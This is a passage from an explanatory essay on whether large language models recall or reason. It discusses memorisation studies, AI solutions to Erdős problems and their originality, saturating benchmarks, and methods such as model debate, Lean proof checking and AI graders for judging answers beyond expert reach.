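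The older pattern still appears in some settings. *Code over Words* (January 2026) tested models on games whose rules contradict the usual meanings of words. When the rules were in plain language, Llama 3 70B stuck to the usual meanings more than the 8B model did. When the same rules were written as code, the larger model did better. This suggests that the larger model could follow such rules, but familiar words interfered. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (September 2026) finds that models still struggle to use informative names in a program while recognising that changing the names leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. It gives strong associations from training as a plausible cause but does not claim to have identified the mechanism.

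### Whether generalisation grows as well

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared Pythia models of 13 million to 12 billion parameters with the text they had learned from. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and counted how often the pairs occurred together in the Pile. From these counts they estimated how strongly the training data linked an answer phrase a to a question phrase q:

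P(a | q) = C(q, a) / C(q)

Here C(q, a) is how often the two phrases occur in the same document, and C(q) is how often the question phrase occurs. If "capital of France" occurs 1,000 times and "Paris" accompanies it 600 times, the estimate is 0.6. The researchers then measured how closely a model's answer probabilities followed the ranking in the data. They called a close match memorisation and a departure generalisation.

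Larger models followed the training data more closely on trivia questions but less closely on the MMLU questions that call for reasoning. Their translations also contained more phrase pairs that did not occur in the Pile. Performance improved with size on all these tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models' gains on trivia come from memorisation and their gains on reasoning tasks come from generalisation.

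The study's weak point is its definition of generalisation, because a model that departs from the frequencies in its training data may be reasoning or may be producing nonsense. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so the researchers measured performance by how closely the models' written solutions resembled the official ones. They also checked for leaked test questions by looking for long runs of shared words, which misses most semantic duplicates. The evidence is stronger for translation, where performance rose with the number of new phrase pairs.

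*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Scylla, a test that compares a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar data as tasks become more complex. Across 28 models, the performance gap first widened and then narrowed as complexity increased. In larger models, the gap peaked on more complex tasks.

Both sides of the argument can use this result. Larger models coped with unfamiliar data on tasks where smaller ones had depended on memory, which looks like progress in generalisation. But testers need harder problems to tell memory from generalisation in a larger model, and these require more expertise to write and mark.

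Memorisation and generalisation can also grow together in a way that makes each answer harder to judge. As before, let m be the share of questions whose answers a model recalls, and g its chance of solving each of the others. The share of its correct answers that it recalled is

m / (m + (1 − m)g)

If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the problems (m = 0.2) and solves half of the rest (g = 0.5), it recalled a third of its correct answers. If a larger successor has memorised 60% (m = 0.6) and solves 90% of the rest (g = 0.9), it is far better at solving new problems, yet it recalled about 63% of its correct answers. Someone who saw only the correct answers could easily conclude that the successor reasons less.

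### Who can check the training data

Wang and colleagues could count phrases because the Pile is public and other researchers had built an index of it. Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data because that data is also open. The fourth premise is therefore true of the leading commercial models but not of every model. It is true of those models because of company policy, not growth, and a company could let independent auditors search its data without publishing it.

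Larger training sets are harder to search. An index can quickly find exact phrases even in a very large collection, but it cannot find semantic duplicates. The search for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data covered only a small part of it.

Outsiders without access to the training data can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. The usual method checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Morris and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a score on which 0.5 amounts to guessing. The score fell from 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million short passages to 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million. The researchers predict that for modern models, which train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, this method will do no better than guessing on an average passage.

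An average passage is the hardest to detect, because the model has probably seen it only once. Benchmarks are easier, since they often appear many times and a tester can combine the evidence from all their questions, as CoDeC does. But outsiders are losing the ability to tell whether a model saw one particular question.

### Whether wider success makes up for weaker evidence

A tester can ask several questions, and if they are unrelated, the ratios multiply, so n correct answers in a row favour reasoning over pure recall by a factor of (0.9/c)ⁿ. With c at 0.76, 17 correct answers provide about as much evidence as one correct answer with c at 0.05. By this argument, a model's success across many fields is good evidence of reasoning, even if each answer is weak evidence by itself.

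Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each question's presence in the training data is independent of the others'. Questions from the same benchmark are not independent, because a single leaked file may contain all of them. In the worst case, a perfect score on 500 leaked questions is no stronger evidence of reasoning than one correct answer.

Testers can also keep c low by choosing questions whose answers nobody has published, such as random sums, newly written problems or, at the extreme, unsolved problems. More training data does little to help a model that only recalls answer these. The leading models now do well on many such questions, so pure recall no longer believably explains everything they do.

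Approximate retrieval is much harder to rule out this way. Schwartz's Möbius band problem was new, for example, but three systems solved it by translating his published proof. To judge how strongly such a success points to reasoning, a tester would need to know how often a model without any general method could adapt a proof in this way. Nobody has measured that rate, and it probably rises as the training data includes more methods and models get better at combining them.

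## When a model solves a problem that was thought to be open

A problem that nobody has solved is an ideal held-out test, because there is no existing answer for a model to recall. Outsiders can use it without searching the training data or trusting a company's account of it. But the mathematical literature is so large that nobody can be sure an obscure question is still unsolved.

Many of the best-known cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered questions through them, sometimes offering a cash prize for a solution. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on it were marked open. Mathematicians rarely cite solutions to the minor ones, and some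 papers that contain a solution don't mention Erdős, so a published answer can go unnoticed for decades.

### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. According to Howlett's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026), Sawhney put it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then looked for more. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they list published solutions to ten problems and published progress on ten others.

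Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

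In those cases ChatGPT had named its sources. When a model writes out a proof and cites nothing, it is harder to know where the proof came from. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A model's solution to problem 897 also turned out to be essentially identical to one already in the literature.

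Other published answers were in places where few specialists would look. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089, although the paper's author did not have Erdős's question in mind. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Olympiad problems are common practice material, so a model's training data could easily have included this one without any mention of Erdős.

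Also in January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists five apparently new solutions and eight old ones found by the search. Quanta Magazine reports four new and nine old. On either count, most of the problems the team settled already had a published answer.

An earlier solution shows that a model could have recalled the answer, but not that it did. Recall is more likely if the two proofs are essentially identical, as with problem 897, but two people who apply the same standard technique to a short problem may well write the same proof independently.

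### Problem 728 and Tao's grading

Barreto and Price kept trying, and on 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. Some of the model's earlier failures on open problems may therefore have been due more to the prompt than to the mathematics.

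A program called Aristotle confirmed that the proof was correct using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. To find out whether the proof was new, people had to search the literature, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had been unofficially keeping track of such claims, called the result a milestone. But he noted that the model had received some feedback on a first attempt, that the website's users had needed to reconstruct what Erdős meant to ask, and that the search had turned up similar results with similar proofs.

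Later that month Tao sorted the solutions so far into four kinds.

| Who did the work | What the solutions were like |
|---|---|
| A model alone | Short and mostly standard, often with a very similar result already in the literature |
| A model building on an existing solution | Improvements, such as turning a partial solution into a full one |
| People and models together, with models supplying key steps | Moderately complicated and new |
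| People, with models helping on code, references or pictures | Difficult research papers |

In his view, the more a model did by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. By February, AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved since October, and Howlett reports that most of this help was literature search. This is roughly what one would expect if models mainly retrieve. Two results that spring fitted this pattern much less well.

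### A wrong turn that the specialists shared

In April 2026 Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro and got a proof from a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each such set A a score:

f(A) = sum of 1 / (a log a) over every a in A

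The example scores about 0.91, and the set of all primes scores about 1.64. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in his doctoral thesis that no such set can score higher. Erdős also guessed that if every number in the set is very large, the highest possible score falls towards 1. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, without success.

People who knew how others had attacked the problem judged the proof to be original. Tao told Scientific American that everyone had begun with the same sequence of moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, explains that they had first translated the problem into the language of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro left it in its original form and used a formula well known in neighbouring fields but which nobody had tried on this problem.

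The proof therefore applied a known formula to a problem that people had not connected to it. Tao concluded that the problem was perhaps easier than it had seemed. But he also said that the proof offered a new way to think about large numbers, and Lichtman expected it to help with related problems. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the model's write-up was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant.

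### The planar unit distance conjecture

The next result concerned a much more famous problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had included it in a list of ten important Erdős problems, which he published on 16 April to answer people who thought, after the early AI solutions, that all of Erdős's questions were trivial.

Square grids are a good place to start. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, any point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5 from it, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances, which gives nearly 6n pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed that larger grids and better-chosen distances give about

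n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The disproof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a simplified proof, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of them, Will Sawin, soon raised ε to about 0.014, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The largest possible ε could still be as high as 1/3.

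The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer number systems that behave similarly. The natural way to extend the grid is to take larger and larger pieces of one of these systems. Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever system is used, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to continue. The model instead fixed the size of the piece and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complex systems.

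OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, and he soon became convinced it was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean that assumes two older theorems the proof cites.

The specialists could also trace parts of the solution to earlier work. Work by Golod and Shafarevich implies that suitable number systems exist. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published a stronger construction than the model needed. Another step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new part was using an infinite sequence of number systems for this problem, which the model did in a more complicated way than necessary.

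According to Bloom, a person would have found the proof only by spending a long time on the problem, trying seriously to disprove something that Erdős believed, thinking other number systems worth exploring, and knowing enough theory to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He had looked for a counterexample in other number systems and thought of sequences of increasing complexity, but found them too daunting to pursue. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

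### Epoch AI's set of 68 conjectures

Wood also points out that we can't tell from one success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained more broadly that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. He added that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

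Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 paper for Epoch AI. From 652 open problems, Bloom selected 65 that he considered among the hardest and most interesting. These gave 68 conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

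Whether a problem counts as "open" still depends on what Bloom knows, but specialists have studied most of these problems for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than for problem 333 or 1089. The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000.

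| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Different arguments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős believed that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction people had found, the largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

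The last column of the table is useful evidence about recall. A model reproducing one stored proof would probably give much the same argument each time, but Astra found three arguments for each of two problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that they have examined the proofs only superficially, and they consider it partly subjective whether two proofs are really different. Different arguments could also be adapted from different published methods.

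A Lean proof also doesn't show that the formal statement captures what Erdős meant. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom counted these as nine statements from seven problems, and considered only four of those problems unambiguously solved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute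 of Technology has asked it to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

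In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

These checks mostly concern correctness. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new, although the article's title calls the proofs novel. To check novelty, someone would have to repeat the kind of search people made for problem 728 for hundreds of results.

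Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself. If so, the model could not have recalled published answers, because nobody had asked the questions before. But such questions may be open only because nobody has tried them, and their answers may follow easily from known results.

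A search of the published literature also cannot settle whether a solution drew on unpublished work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

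### Why originality is harder to judge than correctness

When First Proof's first results came out in February, Howlett observed that it is harder to judge whether a proof is original than whether it is correct because, as Litt told him, everything in mathematics has some precedent. A referee checking a proof can stop when every step is sound, but someone judging originality has to compare the proof with everything published before it and decide how different it must be to count as original.

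Citations are less helpful for judging whether a model had an idea independently than for judging whether a person did. Wood notes that professional norms require mathematicians to cite what influenced them, so when one leaves out closely related work, colleagues assume that they did not know of it and had the idea independently. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem did not properly cite closely related work, but the model had in some sense already encountered that work.

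Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection as Wood, suggests a way to put a rough number on how surprising a proof is. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, coded as briefly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Ten bits allow about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That takes only one bit, although Gowers would count it as more because nearly everyone expected a proof. Another hint might be to try a sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

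Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which introduced several surprising ideas to the field. He calls this speculation, and nobody has measured either proof in this way. He also says that if a person had submitted the unit distance paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation.

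If a problem really was open, a model that proves it correctly can't have recalled the answer. The proof doesn't show how far the model went beyond combining methods it had learned, but the same is true of much human mathematics. Litt compares the unit distance proof to Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments. Few people would deny that Dvir and Huang reasoned just because their proofs were short or drew on earlier work. Anyone who denies that models reason on the grounds that they recombine known methods therefore needs to explain what human mathematicians do differently.

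Gowers's measure suggests that a recombining model should do well when the necessary pieces exist but few people know all of them, and badly when a problem needs a long series of new ideas. Bloom told Physics World in late May (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026) that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. The results claimed in the October manuscripts span many more areas than the Erdős problems do, so specialists who work through them can see whether the successful proofs still need only a few hints.

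## Whether the questions will outrun the people who can judge them

Specialists can still work through OpenAI's October manuscripts, if slowly. If models keep improving, there may come a time when hardly anyone can judge such work. One argument for expecting this does not depend on the number of experts falling. It has three premises:

1. To tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, a person must be able to solve the problem, or at least check a solution, and must know what was already in print.
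2. A question reveals something new about the best models only if it lies near the limit of what they can do.
3. That limit is rising.

Together these imply that fewer people will be able to judge the models' answers, even if the number of experts stays the same. Suppose a field has 10,000 trained people whose ability follows a bell curve, and only those above the models' limit can judge the models' answers. If the limit is one standard deviation above the average, about 1,600 people qualify. At two standard deviations about 230 do, and at three only about 14. Each further standard deviation rules out a larger share of the people who still qualified.

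The third premise has held so far, as the jump on FrontierMath's hardest problems showed. The first premise is too strong in one respect, because checking a solution often takes less ability than finding it, so a person somewhat below the models' limit may still be a competent judge. A judge also needs to know the literature. Scientific American reported that the models in First Proof's second batch were particularly good at finding obscure references, and a judge who relied on memory would miss some of these. But the judge can use the same tools, as people did when they had ChatGPT search for published solutions to Erdős problems.

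### How a question stops separating models

The second premise comes from the theory of educational testing. A common formula there gives the probability that someone with ability b correctly answers a question of difficulty d:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − d))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, P is 50%. One answer provides P(1 − P) of information about ability, which is largest at that point and close to zero when the model is almost certain to succeed or fail. The table applies the formula to two models with abilities of 4 and 5.

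| Difficulty of the question | Weaker model's chance | Stronger model's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

For models near this level, one question of difficulty 4.5 is as informative as 23 questions of difficulty 0. But that question becomes less useful as models improve. If the next two models have abilities of 8 and 9, the gap between them on the same question shrinks to less than 2 points. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that HumanEval is already saturated, with nearly identical scores for the top systems.

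### The benchmark-ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into an economic argument. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument that wears out and needs constant renewal. In a simplified form of their model, the benchmark's validity B changes from one period to the next as

B_next = (1 − δ)B + A

where δ is the share of validity lost as models improve and questions leak, and A is the validity that new questions add. Suppose a benchmark starts at 1, loses 40% of its validity each year and gains 0.2 from new questions. It falls to 0.8 after one year and 0.68 after two, and eventually settles at A/δ, or 0.5. If faster progress doubles the yearly loss to 80%, it settles at 0.25 unless people also double what they add.

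Making a benchmark more valid becomes more expensive because the new questions have to be near the limit of what models can do. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing such questions takes deep knowledge of a field, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. In their view, ten thousand people with less expertise could not replace a hundred who have all three, because most of the larger group's questions would be too easy. They add that companies will spend too little on public benchmarks, since everyone benefits from a good one but the company that pays for it gets only part of the value.

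Much of this follows from the model's assumptions alone. The model assumes that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with difficulty, which leads to the conclusion that replacement costs also rise ever more steeply. It predicts underinvestment because it assumes that producers capture only part of the benefit. Both assumptions are plausible, but the paper measures neither.

Its evidence on scarcity comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Esposito is the company's chief economist, and micro1 has an obvious interest in expert evaluators being seen as scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than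 for the easiest quarter, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience.

These figures suggest that clients will pay more for difficult evaluation. They compare different tasks rather than different years, so they cannot show that suitable evaluators became scarcer as models improved. They also don't show whether the well-paid evaluators could tell a recalled answer from one a model had worked out.

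In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two people who build benchmarks are less worried about the cost. Tom Adamczewski accepts that tests will become more expensive but expects people to pay, because knowing what AI can do also becomes more valuable. His colleague Greg Burnham points to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Its makers had experts try one another's questions, and he thinks models exhausted it only about two years later. Adamczewski also guesses, with little confidence, that AI tools double the speed of his work on benchmarks. But for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, Burnham finds that the bottleneck is coming up with suitable problems, which AI is not yet good at.

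### When nobody can write the answer key

Money can buy more of a scarce expert's time, but it can't buy a skill that nobody has. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the name "post-comprehension regime" to a situation in which the usual benchmarks can no longer measure significant progress in the best models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

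- People cannot reliably write questions at the models' limit.
- Nobody can practically verify a proposed reference answer.
- Nobody can evaluate a model's answer as a whole.
- People cannot tell whether a question is hard or just ambiguous or badly posed, so labels such as "difficult" lose their meaning.

Marro and colleagues think benchmarking is already entering this situation. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K's school problems, but Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME competition almost as soon as the problems came out. The errors in FrontierMath are some evidence for the second condition, because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI was able to address the errors, which suggests that reliable answer keys are still possible to produce, though it has become hard.

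Their remedy relies on the fact that confirming one specific error can be much easier than confirming that a whole answer is right. Suppose a long argument depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, including people who cannot follow the rest of the argument. The procedure has five steps:

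1. One model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models look for faults in both. If judges uphold a single objection, the researchers discard the question.
3. A second model answers the question. The model that wrote it either accepts this answer or alleges a specific error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
4. The two models may debate the allegation for up to five turns each. Models that are not involved then vote on it.
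5. If the vote is not unanimous, a person rules on that allegation alone.

An answer counts as correct if no allegation against it succeeds. The researchers then use a version of the formula above to estimate how well each model answers and sets questions. Difficulty comes from the results, so nobody has to label a question as hard in advance.

### The test on eight models

Marro and colleagues tried this on eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, which gave 2,464 pairings of a question with a model answering it. In 1,897 of these, the question had survived the second step. The four strongest models produced an acceptable question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 8, even with up to five attempts at each.

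People had to rule on only 44 disputes over answers. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their results in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85). Scores calculated from some of the questions also predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for a simple baseline.

The small number of human rulings offers only limited reassurance. In 1,201 of the 1,226 cases where an answer counted as correct (98%), the model that wrote the question accepted the answer and there was no further review. If that model missed an error, the procedure counted a wrong answer as correct without any person seeing it.

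To look for missed errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. It found that the two answers contradicted each other in 4.2% of pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure improves as the models do. But the check cannot find an error that two models share, and models with similar training data may well make the same mistakes.

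They also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the rankings hardly changed, even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. From this they suggest that people could judge models much stronger than themselves. However, people had settled only about 2% of the results, so replacing them could not have changed much. The mathematics was also within human reach. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a problem, suited to a course in algebraic geometry, about finding the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, and could skip questions outside their competence.

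The procedure also works only in fields where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can point to and check. Marro and colleagues leave open whether it would work for policy analysis or ethical reasoning, where two competent people may disagree without either making an identifiable mistake.

### Recalled answers also survive criticism

Even in mathematics, the procedure shows only that an answer survived criticism, and an answer copied from a textbook will survive at least as easily as one that a model worked out. Recall is a real possibility here because the published example questions are close to standard course material, and the models that wrote the questions learned mathematics from much the same public text as the models that answered them.

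Critics could also be allowed to allege that an answer was already in print, if they named the source. A person would then only have to compare two texts, not search the whole literature. But a source might exist even if no critic found one, and finding one would show only that the model could have recalled the answer. Where a model had adapted published work, as with Schwartz's Möbius band proof, a specialist would still have to decide how much the model had added.

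### Proof checkers and other programs

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean could take over much of the judging. Lean applies the same fixed rules whoever wrote the proof, so a person who trusts the checker has to understand only the statement and its definitions. This makes an objection from Marro and colleagues seem too pessimistic. They argue that using a checker only moves the problem when an AI writes the proof, because people have to take a proof on trust if it is too long to read.

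Reading the statement still takes some expertise. Others had already translated 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's set into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI translate the remaining 18. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that these had passed Epoch AI's first review, but that "we are not Lean experts" and that the organisation was looking for people who were. A reviewer needs to know both Lean and the mathematics, but has only a few lines to read instead of a whole proof.

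Marro and colleagues argue more convincingly that many important tasks are hard to formalise, and that a formal statement may itself be wrong. A proof checker also does not show whether a proof is copied or original, though it can check each step for specialists, which leaves them more time to compare the proof with earlier work.

Programs can check software in a similar way. In MirrorCode, a benchmark Adamczewski works on, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but whose code it cannot read. The original program supplies the right outputs, so nobody has to write an answer key. Testers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program, and sizes can range from about ten lines of code to, in principle, tens of millions. The largest program a model had definitely rebuilt by the time of the podcast had about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski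 guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

This largely solves the shortage of people who can mark difficult work. It helps less with separating reasoning from recall, because the original code may be in the model's training data, as with the compilers Howard discussed. A tester could reduce that risk by commissioning new programs, but would need engineers to write them.

### AI graders and the hours they might save

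Most professional work has no proof checker. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) shows how long human grading can take. The researchers, who work at the company Sovrano AI, had 47 professionals write 413 business tasks based on cases they knew. Two specialists then independently graded six models' answers to each task. The answers were long, and each specialist needed about five hours per task, or more than 4,000 hours in total.

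The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, met the passing standard on 56.9% of the tasks. Answers written by the professionals passed 92.4% of the time on a sample of 33 tasks. Each task was rewritten, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of its requirements, so these figures do not show how often models fail at ordinary executive work. The rewriting is also evidence that questions hard enough for current models take a lot of effort to produce.

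More expert time does not guarantee agreement, either. When two specialists ranked the same six answers, their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means they agreed on which of two answers was better about two times in three. Guessing would give one in two. Arnal and colleagues also note that the models did worst on "reasoning", and take this as a sign that models are better at producing text than at "true intelligent reasoning". But the specialists rated the logic of the written answers, so a model could score well by adapting a sound argument from its training data, or badly after working through the case and making a mistake.

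AI graders might save some of these hours. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, where most of them work, builds such graders. Experts explain how they judge particular answers, staff turn the explanations into written standards, and other experts use those standards to label a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an AI grader until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible.

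The grader scored 0.81 and 0.97 against the experts' consensus on two measures of source quality in AI-written news answers, and 0.86 on political neutrality, where 1 is perfect agreement. Leading models without this preparation did considerably worse on source quality. The company was assessing its own product, and only on news. The method also required several hundred hours of interviews across various fields, so it still depends on scarce experts, though it applies their judgement to more answers than they could grade themselves. It should work best where standards change slowly, and less well on new kinds of problem for which experts have not yet agreed on standards.

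AI graders can help more directly with detecting recall. Gemini, for example, picked out semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, which would have taken people far too long. It could do this only because the data was public.

Using an existing group of human judges can also save time. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, who could draw on decades of practice, graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends this approach for other work. Research mathematics has journal referees, but they are slow, and First Proof's referees found even a small number of AI proofs hard to check.

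### Pooling many weak judgements

Many people together might judge reliably even if no single person can. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested this in *Human or Machine?* with problems in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. They collected some problems from professors and had GPT-5 write others. Another AI model then rewrote all of them in one style to remove differences in wording. Finally, 35 doctoral students and 32 undergraduates, all with some training in the subject, each classified 40 problems as originally written by a person or by AI.

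The students were right 50.9% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. To test how well their answers would match the true labels by luck, the researchers pooled all 2,680 classifications and repeatedly shuffled the labels. Only about 14 shuffles in 1,000 matched the answers as well as the real labels did. When students could see solutions and were at least moderately confident, their pooled accuracy rose to 53.4%. Without solutions, they showed no sign of being able to tell the problems apart.

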